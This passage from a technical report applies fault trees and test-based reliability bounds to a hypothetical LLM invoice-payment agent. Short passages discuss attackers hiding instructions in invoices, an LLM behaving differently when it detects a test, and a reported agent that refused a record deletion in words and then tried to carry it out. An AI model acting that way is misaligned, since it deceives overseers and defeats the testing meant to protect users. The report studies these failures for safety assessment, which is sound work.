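| C and H both use M | {t}, {m}, {r, c, h}, {p, c, h} |
| C and H use sources of their own, but P and C share an LLM | {t}, {s, h}, {r, c, h}, {m, c, h}, {p, c, h} |

The program finds {s, h} only if the architecture model records that P and C share an LLM. An assessor could list the LLM as a shared resource, and the program would then add s to both components, much as Joshi and colleagues' AADL tool treats a shared processor.

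### The cut sets of the fully annotated agent

The full annotations add three events to the design in which C uses M: M may have no record (o), the invoice may be forged (f), and the hold may release a payment without H's answer (g). P also uses R's number only when M returns nothing. Substitution gives:

P wrong = p OR m OR (o AND (r OR f))

C passes = c OR m OR (o AND (r OR f))

The two expressions are the same except for p and c, so requiring both leaves everything they share, plus the combination of p and c:

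TOP = t OR ((m OR (o AND r) OR (o AND f) OR (p AND c)) AND (h OR g))

This expression has nine minimal cut sets: {t}, {m, h}, {o, r, h}, {o, f, h}, {p, c, h}, and the last four again with g in place of h.

The company can already conclude that T is the only single point of failure. The developers could add a step that compares the bank's confirmation with the transfer that H approved and stops the payment if they differ. The set {t} would then also contain the failure of the new step. For safety mechanisms in cars, Meurville and colleagues likewise recommend checking that the cut sets contain more than one event if a mechanism protects against a fault.

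Four of the nine cut sets contain g. If the developers change the hold so that it stays closed when H does not answer, and the new code works, all four disappear. The change will sometimes delay payments, but the company can see its benefit without estimating anyone's reliability.

The list also shows which safeguards some errors bypass. The event c appears only together with p, which confirms that C protects only against P's own slips. Unless P makes many slips, the money for a better LLM for C would be better spent on improving how M gets its records.

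For larger systems the list becomes too long to read from top to bottom. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues analysed several versions of an aircraft's wheel brakes in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*. A version with 9 possible faults had 6 minimal cut sets, and one with 29 had 3,316. To summarise such lists, HiP-HOPS also produces a table that shows, for each basic event, the harmful outcomes it causes alone and those it causes in combination with others. In the payment agent's table, only t would be shown as causing a harmful outcome alone.

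### Comparing two designs

Cut sets can sometimes show which of two designs is safer. If every minimal cut set of design A contains a minimal cut set of design B, anything that makes A fail also makes B fail. A is then at least as safe as B for that top event, whatever the probabilities and however strongly the events depend on one another. For example, the payment agent with independent checks is at least as safe as the one in which C uses M, because {m, c, h} contains {m, h} and their other minimal cut sets are identical.

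The comparison assumes that each basic event is equally likely in both designs. If the accounts department neglects its supplier list, C will miss more errors with the list than it would with M, and the advantage may disappear.

Many pairs of designs have no such ordering. Suppose C uses M and shares its LLM with P, and the company can afford to give C either a separate list or a different LLM, but not both. The separate list leaves {s, h} and the different LLM leaves {m, h}. Neither set contains the other, so which change is better depends on whether shared blind spots or wrong records are more common.

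Voting among several LLMs raises the same difficulty. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages, and combined their answers by majority vote. Let x, y and z be the failures of the three models, and v the failure of the voting program. If the vote counts as failed whenever any two models are wrong, the cut sets are {v}, {x, y}, {x, z} and {y, z}. A system that uses only the first model has the single cut set {x}. With voting, x no longer causes a failure by itself, but v does, and so do y and z together, because the two wrong models outvote the first. In the experiment, the best model made no mistakes in 90 runs on nine substances, and voting did not clearly improve on it.

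Cut sets also don't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Papadopoulos and colleagues used HiP-HOPS to search variants of a ship's fuel system that differed in the number of spare components. An engineer had examined 12 of the 19,683 possible designs and chosen one with two fuel heaters. The program found a cheaper design with one heater that was better value, even after including the higher expected cost of the ship running aground. Judged by cut sets alone, one heater is always worse than two, so the program needed a failure rate for every component to determine that the second heater was not worth its price.

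### Annotations that distort the tree

A generated tree can also contain a single point of failure that the real system does not have. Bozzano and colleagues found one in the tree for the wheel brakes. They describe each component by a contract, which states what the component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The tree's basic events are breaches of these contracts.

The brakes had two redundant control units. An earlier contract for each unit stated that when the pilot pressed the pedal, the unit would either send a braking command or report itself as invalid. A unit that broke this contract could fail to brake and still report itself as valid, so the tree showed each unit as a single point of failure, which contradicted the fault tree in the aviation industry's guidelines. Splitting the contract into one for the command and one for the report removed these false single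 points of failure.

An assessor of the payment agent would make a similar mistake by using one basic event, "C malfunctions", to cover both C altering a correct proposal and C passing a wrong one. The tree would then contain a cut set with only C and H, which implies that C could cause a wrong payment without any error by P, R or M. That cut set would be false because C can only pass a proposal or end the run in this design.

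Mistakes of this kind at least exaggerate the danger. Bozzano and colleagues prove that their method, which analyses the system one level at a time, covers every combination that a more detailed analysis would find, though it may add combinations that cannot cause the failure. The proof assumes that the contracts are correct, and there is no comparable guarantee for causes that an assessor leaves out of an annotation.

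### Loops

The designs so far run straight from the invoice to the payment, but agents often loop. For example, C might send a rejected proposal back to P with a comment so that P can try again. A fault tree cannot contain a loop, and a program that simply followed the connections upstream would go from P to C and back to P forever.

Suppose that P copies a wrong number if C's comment contains one, and that C's comment contains a wrong number either because C made a mistake of its own (e) or because C took the number from P's last proposal. Leaving out the other causes, the annotations combine to:

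P wrong = p OR e OR P wrong

HiP-HOPS cuts the loop where it starts to repeat. Meurville and colleagues explain that the program puts an "always false" marker there and removes every cut set that contains the marker. This leaves p OR e, which is correct because a wrong number has to enter the loop somewhere before it can go round. The program also issues a warning so the analyst can check whether the loop is real or a modelling mistake.

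This method can fail when a loop has more than one entry or exit, because the result may then depend on where the program cuts the loop. Meurville and colleagues call these "crazy loops". HiP-HOPS prints an error message and leaves the engineer to resolve the ambiguity. Agents probably have many such loops, since several of their steps can often call one another.

Other tools treat loops differently:

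- The AADL tool keeps a list of the components it has already visited on the current branch and ignores any error that comes from one of them. The tree below a component can therefore differ from branch to branch, and the tool has to build it again unless the lists are identical. Joshi and colleagues describe their approach as "rather simplistic" and in need of rigorous evaluation.
- AltaRica users can give one value in the loop a starting point and let the program recalculate until nothing changes, with a limit on the number of rounds in case the loop never settles. The analysis considers only the settled state.
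- The contract-based method of Bozzano and colleagues assumes that no circular dependencies exist and leaves them to future work.

AltaRica's approach is risky for an agent that acts during the loop. If P sends a wrong transfer on its second attempt and corrects its plan on the third, the settled state is correct even though the money has already been sent.

Loops through memory cause a further problem. Suppose the agent saves the account number from every completed payment in M. If p, c and h occur together on Monday, M will contain the wrong number on Friday, P will use it, C will find a match, and h alone will be enough to repeat the mistake. Cutting this loop gives the right cut sets for the first wrong payment but does not show that a second one then needs only h. To show this, the assessor can include one copy of the agent for each run and connect Monday's payment to Friday's memory.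 The cut sets for Friday will then include Monday's p, c and h together with Friday's h. This is practical for two or three runs, but a Markov model is better suited to long histories and repeated attempts.

When the program cuts the loops from a tree, the tree also cannot show that a loop might never end. Chen and colleagues report that the coding agent Devin looped for more than a day on a deployment task it could not complete and used up its budget. Their analyser APSIS searches the workflow graph directly for such loops, and an assessor should run a similar check before generating any tree.

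### The order of events

An approval gate works only if events happen in the right order, which an AND gate does not represent. Chen and colleagues found workflows that requested human confirmation at the wrong point, or before any agent had produced something to confirm. If H approves a payment before P has written the final account number, the approval does not protect against P's mistakes. An assessor with only a list of the steps might join P, C and H with an AND gate and give the agent credit for a check that does not happen. The architecture model therefore has to show that H sees the exact transfer that T will carry out.

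Some tools can express the order of failures. The AADL generator produces a priority-AND gate, which requires its inputs to fail in a particular sequence. CAFTA, the commercial program that analyses the resulting trees, calculates it as an ordinary AND gate. This is conservative, because the ordinary gate also counts sequences that do no harm. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues mention that HiP-HOPS can now analyse sequences too.

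### A generator for LLM agents

Tunctürk and colleagues name a tool intended for this kind of system, HiP-HOPS-LLM, and list its code as public. They state that it can generate an agent's failure logic from its LangGraph workflow. In their study of chemical hazards, however, they wrote the failure expressions by hand, and they list using the tool as future work. No evaluation of the tool appears to have been published, so its accuracy on real workflows is unknown.

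In their experiment, the majority vote gave a wrong answer only once. A server error had removed one of the three models, the program fell back on requiring the other two to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. With the fallback in place, a single model's omission could make the vote fail, but the hand-written expression had no branch for this case. Tunctürk and colleagues expect that HiP-HOPS-LLM could include it. Their result suggests testing the tool on workflows with fallbacks, shared memory and loops, and comparing its cut sets with ones that experts have worked out independently.

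### When a larger cut set is the greater danger

Without probabilities, the natural way to rank cut sets is by size, smallest first. This works well if the basic events are about equally rare, because each additional event then makes the combination much less likely. In the payment agent they are not equally rare. The set {t} requires ordinary software to change an account number, a fault that developers can test for thoroughly. The set {o, f, h} requires three events, but M has no record of any new supplier, and a criminal who invents a supplier and sends an invoice causes both o and f.

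Hypothetical figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose T changes the account number in one payment in a million, one invoice in a thousand is a forgery from an invented supplier, and H misses half of these forgeries. The combination {o, f, h} then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 invoices. It is 500 times as likely as {t}, although a ranking by size would put {t} first.

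A limit on the size of the cut sets can have the same effect. Meurville and colleagues report that engineers in the car industry generally consider one or two faults at a time, while those in aerospace often consider up to four or five. With a limit of two, the analysis of the payment agent would omit the forged invoice. The assessor should keep the larger sets and mark the events that are ordinary circumstances, such as a new supplier, or that an attacker can cause. In {o, f, h} only h is unmarked, so the company's protection against an invented supplier depends entirely on how often the approver notices the fraud.

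## Why learned components have no failure rate

To calculate how likely a cut set such as {p, c, h} is, an assessor needs a probability for each of its events. Engineers estimate the probability that a pump fails by observing many pumps. If a thousand pumps of one type run for a thousand hours each and ten of them stop, the estimate is about ten failures in a million hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. This estimate applies to other pumps of that type because they are made on the same production line and face similar heat, vibration and corrosion. These processes act on each pump separately, so every additional pump adds information.

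A thousand copies of an ordinary program add nothing in this way, because they all give the same wrong answer to the same input. Butler and Finelli gave the classic account of the difference in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. Hardware wears out or breaks. Software faults are design faults, which are present from the start and cause a failure only when an input reaches them. A program by itself is either correct or incorrect, and an incorrect one fails at unpredictable times because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order.

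An LLM's faults come from training rather than from a programmer's mistake. Like programming mistakes, they are present from the start, because the LLM's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change between requests.

Butler and Finelli show how something that looks like a failure rate can still arise. If each input causes a failure with the same probability p and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

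1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the hardware formula with Kp in place of the rate λ. Suppose P writes a wrong account number for one invoice in 10,000 and the company receives 20 invoices an hour. Kp is then 0.002 failures per hour. In the last week of the quarter, when three times as many invoices arrive, it rises to 0.006, although P has not changed. This "rate" therefore depends on how many invoices arrive per hour as much as on the model.

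### How much testing a small probability takes

Suppose a component passes n independent tests without a failure. If it fails on each request with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim that a component's probability of failure is at most 0.0001 per demand, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the probability were higher, the component would have had a more than 95 percent chance of failing at least once in those tests. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on one machine.

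Civil aviation sets targets of this size. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one test system and 114 years with 10,000 running in parallel.

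Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to examine whether developers could save time by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aviation target corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

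In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence was limited, and the dependability they could demonstrate even in combination fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

Later readers often credited the paper with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit. They had shown how much failure-free operation a claim needs at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical. By 2011 faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether testers can trust the test oracle,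 which determines whether each answer is right. If the oracle misses half of all failures, n tests with no observed failures support a bound of only 6/n.

### A level of rigour in place of a number

Regulators responded by judging how developers build the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. This work has to be more rigorous when a malfunction would have more severe effects.

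The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach. Under the definitions in its *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a design mistake may cause a failure but does not itself count as one. Replying to objections from Airbus, EASA explained that for development mistakes, the target "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. An aircraft's safety analysis can therefore contain probabilities for random hardware failures and an assurance level for the software.

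IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, likewise recommends stricter practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a reasonable way to get good software, but they were astonished that users of the standard still could not agree on how reliable a system is when its developers follow the practices. They also point out that careful work is evidence that the software may contain no faults, which is a different claim from saying that it has a small but non-zero probability of failure.

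This argument is of little use for an LLM, because nobody expects an LLM to be free of faults. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, data specifies what a machine-learning component should do, and that specification is always incomplete. Mathematical proofs of robustness do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Careful development can still improve an LLM, but it cannot replace measurement as it does for a flight computer.

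Aviation regulators are nevertheless extending the process-based approach to machine learning. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes "learning assurance", a development process for a system's learned parts that runs alongside the usual process for the other parts. It also describes several areas where researchers have yet to find efficient and practicable ways to comply. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

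The company with the payment agent would struggle to follow such a process because it rents its LLM from a provider and has no access to the training data or training records. It can still test the model, but it needs to know how much it can rely on the results.

### What testing can establish

Butler and Finelli's conclusion concerns extremely small probabilities. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

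Safety engineers still disagree about how widely the 1993 results apply. On a mailing list in February 2025, one argued that Littlewood and Strigini had ruled out statistical evidence for safety integrity levels 2 to 4, the upper three of the four levels in IEC 61508. Jones (2025) disputed that reading in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*. The arithmetic supports Jones's view, at least for functions that act only on demand. For these, level 2 requires fewer than one failure in 100 demands and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 tests without a failure for level 2 and 30,000 for level 4, which is feasible if each test is short and its result is easy to check.

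Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can quantify even very high reliability in a system that receives few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in use. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control. An agent that handles 20 invoices an hour is much closer to this exception than to a flight computer. But Butler and Finelli also warn that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct. If a clerk needs one minute per proposal, checking 30,000 tests takes 500 hours.

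For an LLM, then, a probability of failure on demand can be a meaningful quantity. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. For a single task, the probability of failure is

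p = Σ q(x) θ(x),

where q(x) is the share of requests of kind x and θ(x) is the probability that the LLM fails on a request of that kind. Suppose 95 percent of the company's invoices are tidy PDF files, on which P fails once in 10,000 times, and 5 percent are scanned letters, on which it fails once in 100. Then p is about 0.0006. If the share of scanned letters rises to 20 percent, p rises to about 0.002, although P has not changed.

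The formula gives a definite number only if the company has fixed the mix of requests, what counts as a failure, and the version of the LLM. The mix must also match the basic event. For example, event c occurs when C overlooks a wrong proposal, so the relevant requests are the wrong proposals that P produces. If P makes one mistake in 10,000 invoices, 30,000 invoices will yield only about three wrong proposals. Testers can add artificial mistakes, but those may be easier or harder for C to detect than P's own.

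### Complications that widen the interval

An LLM usually chooses each word at random from a weighted list, so the same invoice can lead to a correct proposal in one run and a wrong one in the next. Its probability of failure on one exact input can therefore be anything between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary program that starts from the same state either always fails on that input or never does. Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set it to zero in their experiments for *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, but claimed only that this encourages deterministic outputs.

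The overall p is still well defined, because it averages over the random choices as well as over the requests. Testers can easily overestimate how much they have learned, however. If they run each of 100 invoices 300 times, they have 30,000 runs but only 100 different invoices. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

n_eff = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of runs, k is the number of runs per invoice, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. If runs of the same invoice always agree, ρ is 1 and the 30,000 runs are worth 100 tests. The upper bound is then 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the runs are worth only about 970 tests. The company should spend its testing budget on different invoices before it repeats any of them.

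An unclear criterion for failure also makes the estimate less certain. Yu and colleagues gave agents four tasks and tools to read and write files and run code. In one task, the user wanted a patient's record deleted "just for fun". One agent refused in writing, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database several times and tried to run code that would delete the record. Yu and colleagues scored words and actions separately, so a run like this passes on its words but fails on its actions. In this task they counted any tool use as a failure, even if the agent only opened a file.

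The experiment used four tasks and models as old as GPT-4o, so it shows that such runs happen, but not how common they would be in a current agent. It also shows how much the measured failure rate can depend on the criterion for failure. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 10 are clear failures and the reviewers disagree about another 40. The observed share of failures is then between 1 and 5 percent. A more precise definition of failure will close this gap, but more tests will not.

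A fault tree helps here because each basic event is defined as a particular deviation. In another task, an agent calculated a company's average profit correctly, then repeated the calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. This run counts as a success if the top event is "the user receives a wrong figure", but as a failure if the top event is "the agent wastes its budget".

Conversation history causes more problems. In the run with the patient's record, the harmful action came several turns after the refusal, so a test that ended with the first reply would have recorded a success. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed their method for tasks that each start in a fresh session, and they state that its independence assumption fails when an agent's results depend on earlier ones through memory or tools.

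One "input" can also be defined more broadly, as the whole sequence of interactions in a task or everything since the last restart. If the payment agent starts each invoice with an empty conversation and a fixed copy of M, one invoice is one demand. If M stores the account number from every payment, today's result can depend on anything that has happened since the company installed the agent. The demand is then the agent's entire history, so the company has observed only one demand.

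Testers can simulate more histories, but they may need a great many. To show that fewer than 1 percent of months contain a wrong payment, they need about 300 simulated months without an error, or 900,000 invoices at 3,000 a month. The estimate is still meaningful, but its interval may be too wide to be useful. Testing would require far less simulation if the conversation were cleared after each invoice and only a person could change M.

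### Complications that take away the number's meaning

Test results apply only to the version tested. Butler and Finelli treat a program as new after each repair, and EASA expects an impact analysis for each change to an aircraft whose original certification did not follow a recognised standard for development assurance. A company that rents an LLM can analyse only the changes it knows about. If the provider replaces the model behind the same name, or alters its hidden instructions, without telling anyone, the 30,000 clean tests apply to a component no longer in use. Widening the interval does not solve this, because nobody outside the provider knows how different the new model is.

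A daily check gives limited protection against an unannounced model change. If the company sends 300 test invoices every morning, it has a 95 percent chance of noticing a new version that fails on 1 in 100 invoices. For a version that fails on 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 26 percent, even though that failure rate is ten times the claimed limit of 0.0001. The company is better protected if its contract guarantees a fixed version or if it runs the model on its own machines. The estimate then stays valid until the company chooses to change the model, at which point the new version needs its own tests.

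No contract can determine what attackers send. An operational profile describes requests that people send for ordinary purposes, whereas an attacker looks for a request that makes the agent fail. Suppose P fails on one invoice in 10,000. A company that tests P on 30,000 random invoices has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. An attacker with access to the same model can run the same search with the same chance of success, then send only an invoice that made P fail, so the probability of failure on the attacker's invoices may be close to 1.

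Traditional safety analysis does not cover deliberate attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage from its definition of an external event, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat security as a separate property from reliability. In image recognition, models can be much less accurate on images altered by an attacker than on ordinary ones. The National Academies report that the best models had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark that uses such altered images.

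Testers can still measure how often a specific attack succeeds, for example by making 50 attempts with a known way of hiding instructions in an invoice. This is a conditional probability, and it belongs in the fault tree below an AND gate with the event "somebody tries this attack". That event has no stable probability, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working and send many more invoices once one gets through.

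Every estimate from testing assumes that a component fails as often in the tests as in use. The National Academies describe one way this assumption can be wrong, called sim-to-real shift, in which a system trained on simulations meets different conditions in the real world. Tests can also mislead because an LLM may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. Invented supplier names, round amounts and a bank that confirms every transfer at once could all reveal that no real money is at stake.

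Suppose the LLM recognises a share d of the tests and never fails in those, while in the others it behaves as it does in use. A clean run of n tests then supports a bound of

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − d)).

If d is 0.9, the 30,000 clean tests support a claim of 0.001 rather than 0.0001. Test detection only widens the interval when the company knows d, but if d is unknown, it could be close to 1, and the tests provide no useful upper bound. Running more tests of the same kind would not help. The company could instead run the agent on copies of its real invoices with the payment tool disconnected, or start with real payments and have a person check every one. Both give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested, though a disconnected payment tool may itself be a sign.

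For the payment agent, the company can obtain a probability per invoice for r and p if it fixes the versions of R and P, resets the agent between invoices and tests it on real invoices. These figures apply to invoices from honest suppliers. A forged invoice (f) has no such probability, because its frequency depends on what criminals decide. In {o, f, h}, the cut set in which a criminal invents a supplier, the company can at most measure how often the approver misses a stated kind of forgery.

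## Bounding a learned component's failure probability from tests

For a basic event such as p, in which the planner writes a wrong account number, the company can use its own tests to replace the missing failure rate with a probability interval. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the failure and how testers will recognise it.
2. Divide the requests into classes of roughly equal difficulty.
3. Test the component on each class.
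4. Compute an interval for the failure probability in each class.
5. Weight the classes by the operational profile to get an interval for the component.
6. Calculate the fault tree once with the lower ends of all the intervals and once with the upper ends.

The component's annotation defines the failure, but testers must still recognise it when it occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one has occurred, because human reviewers and LLM judges make mistakes in both directions. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose P fails on 1 percent of invoices, and an LLM judge misses a fifth of these failures and rejects 2 percent of the correct proposals. The testers will count about 2.8 percent failures, nearly three times the true share. A clerk can remove the false alarms by rechecking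 only the proposals that the judge rejected.

The classes have to be recognisable from the request itself, or the company cannot sort its past requests by class. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using the type of task, its difficulty and the available evidence. In their study of chemical hazards, they sorted substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which a deployed system would not have before it had done its work. They note that a deployment would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule.

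Developers who want to find faults look for difficult and suspicious cases, whereas an assessor needs cases that resemble ordinary use. Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A benchmark of hard problems can therefore reveal many weaknesses without showing how often a user will meet them. The company may still test difficult invoices more heavily than easy ones, as long as it then weights each class by how often it occurs in use.

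Those weights come from a log of past requests. If m of the M requests in the log belong to a class, Tunctürk and colleagues place the expected share of that class between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s).

The number s works like a few extra requests whose class is unknown. With s = 2, a log of 1,000 invoices with 50 scanned letters gives a share between 5.0 and 5.2 percent, and a log of 20 invoices with one scanned letter gives a share between 4.5 and 13.6 percent. The formula covers only the uncertainty from a short log. If the company expects new suppliers who send mostly scanned letters, it has to widen the interval by judgement.

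### Two failures in 200 tests

The same idea gives an interval for a failure probability. Suppose P writes two wrong account numbers in tests on 200 different scanned letters. A Bayesian estimate combines these results with a prior, which is what the assessor believed before the tests. A prior of weight 2 counts as much as two additional, imaginary tests. An assessor with no good reason to choose one prior can use an imprecise prior, which leaves open how many of those two tests failed. The estimate then ranges from 2/202, or 1.0 percent, if neither failed, to 4/202, or 2.0 percent, if both did.

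The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the same results is much wider, from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Two or more failures in 200 tests would be very unlikely if the true probability were below 0.1 percent, and two or fewer would be very unlikely if it were above 3.6 percent.

The interval from 1.0 to 2.0 percent shows how much the best estimate depends on the prior, while the interval from 0.1 to 3.6 percent shows how far off the testers' estimate could be because of chance in the selection of letters. A component that fails on 3 percent of requests still has about a 6 percent chance of producing two or fewer failures in 200 tests, so 2.0 percent should not be treated as a worst case.

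More testing also shrinks the two intervals at different speeds. With 20 failures in 2,000 tests, the imprecise prior gives 1.0 to 1.1 percent, while the confidence interval is still 0.6 to 1.5 percent. An assessor who reports only the imprecise-prior interval will seem to know the probability far more precisely than the tests justify. One remedy is to compute a 95 percent Bayesian interval for every allowed prior and report the lowest and highest endpoints. For two failures in 200 tests, this gives about 0.1 to 4.3 percent.

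### From the intervals to the top event

An assessor with ten uncertain basic events might expect to have to try every combination of high and low values. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, two calculations are enough. For any basic event A with probability a,

P(top) = a × P(top | A) + (1 − a) × P(top | not A).

In a fault tree where an additional failure can never prevent the top event, P(top | A) is at least as large as P(top | not A) for any basic event A, so raising P(A) cannot lower P(top). P(top) is therefore lowest when every basic event's probability is at the lower end of its range and highest when every one is at the upper end. This holds if the basic events are independent, or if the assumed dependence between them preserves the same ordering.

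The rule does not hold for a tree with a NOT gate. Suppose the top event is a wrong payment that goes through because P made a mistake and the program did not crash. A higher crash probability makes the top event less likely, so the top event's upper bound uses the upper end of the interval for P's mistakes and the lower end of the interval for crashes.

In the example, suppose P makes no mistakes on 3,000 tidy PDF invoices. With a prior of weight 2, its failure probability on these is between 0 and 0.07 percent. Scanned letters make up 5.0 to 5.2 percent of the invoices, and P's failure probability on them is between 1.0 and 2.0 percent. Weighting the two intervals by each type's share of the invoices gives about 0.05 to 0.17 percent for p, P's overall failure probability. If the checker C misses 5 of 50 wrong proposals, the interval for c, its probability of missing one, is 9.6 to 13.5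 percent. If P and C fail independently, multiplying the lower ends of the intervals for p and c, and then the upper ends, gives between 5 and 22 wrong proposals that get past C per 100,000 invoices.

These are again ranges of best estimates. The calculation is the same for confidence intervals, but confidence in the result may be lower than in each input. If ten inputs each have a 95 percent interval, the chance that all ten contain the true values may be as low as 50 percent. Using 99.5 percent intervals instead keeps the overall confidence at 95 percent or more.

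Engineers can also work backwards from a safety target for the whole system to a target for each learned component. Dong, Huang and colleagues did this for a robot, using fault trees, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022). They then estimated how often an image classifier would be wrong on a random input from its operational profile. If the company tolerates one wrong proposal getting past C in 100,000 invoices, and C misses 13.5 percent of wrong proposals, P may fail on at most one invoice in about 13,500. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 40,000 tests without a failure to support that claim, so it might find it cheaper to improve C.

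### HIP-LLM and evidence shared between classes

So far we have estimated each class of request separately. But a component that often misreads scanned letters may also be weaker on photographs of invoices, and an assessor with only a few photographs would want to use the results on letters too. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in 2025, allows this by using a hierarchy of broad domains, such as coding and reasoning, each divided into classes. Results in one class influence the estimates for other classes in the same domain but not in other domains.

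Within a domain, the method assumes that the success probability θ of each class comes from a shared distribution,

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is the average success probability across the domain and ν describes how similar the classes are. If ν is large, a class with few tests gets an estimate close to the average. If ν is small, each class depends mainly on its own results. The assessor does not know μ or ν, so each gets a prior with two parameters, and all four parameters vary over intervals. The program repeats the analysis for many settings and reports the outermost results. For example, a belief that the model succeeds 80 to 90 percent of the time, held about as firmly as if it came from 30 to 100 observations, translates into a particular range for each parameter.

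The method then weights the classes and domains by the operational profile. The results also apply to long runs of requests. For example, a component that fails on 1 percent of requests has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 requests without a failure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models and four public benchmarks. Two sets of reading questions show the influence of the request mix most clearly. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of one set correctly and 55 percent of the other, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent. If the harder set's share of requests rises from 10 to 90 percent, these scores imply that GPT-4o's overall success rate falls from 87 to 59 percent and Sonnet 4.5's only from 89 to 85 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but the success rate of a model with uneven abilities will always depend more on the mix of requests.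 The experiment shows how to use a profile but not how to obtain one, because its weights came from benchmark sizes instead of real use.

They also ran a simulation in which they set the true success rate to 58.6 percent. With the smaller of two samples and the correct profile, the best estimates across the priors ranged from 57.4 to 58.2 percent, all below the true value. The wider 90 percent interval, from 54.5 to 61.0 percent, included it. As with the two failures in 200 tests, it would be a mistake to treat the range of best estimates as a bound. The published figures for the larger sample are less useful, because two of the three ranges of best estimates lie outside their own 90 percent intervals, which is impossible.

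To examine the method's restriction to fresh sessions, the researchers asked one model about 300 questions in a single conversation, and the retained text grew to about 200 kilobytes. When they raised the assumed success rate in that class from 91.5 to 94.0 and 94.5 percent, the overall estimate rose smoothly. This shows how the formulas respond to a different input, but not that the method stays accurate when earlier mistakes cause later ones. For the payment agent, the company could use HIP-LLM on P and C if it clears the conversation after each invoice and keeps M fixed during the tests.

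### A vote among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues (November 2026) propagated the intervals from HIP-LLM through the failure logic of a system with several models. In their test on chemical hazard statements, they counted an answer from one model or from the vote as correct only if it exactly matched the European Chemicals Agency's record.

The researchers submitted each of nine substances ten times to each of three models, for a total of 270 calls, and lost three calls to server errors. Two substances had a single hazard statement and seven had several. The researchers had no usage log, so they declared an operational profile of 20 percent single-statement substances and 80 percent multi-statement substances.

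| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability, counting calls | Failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
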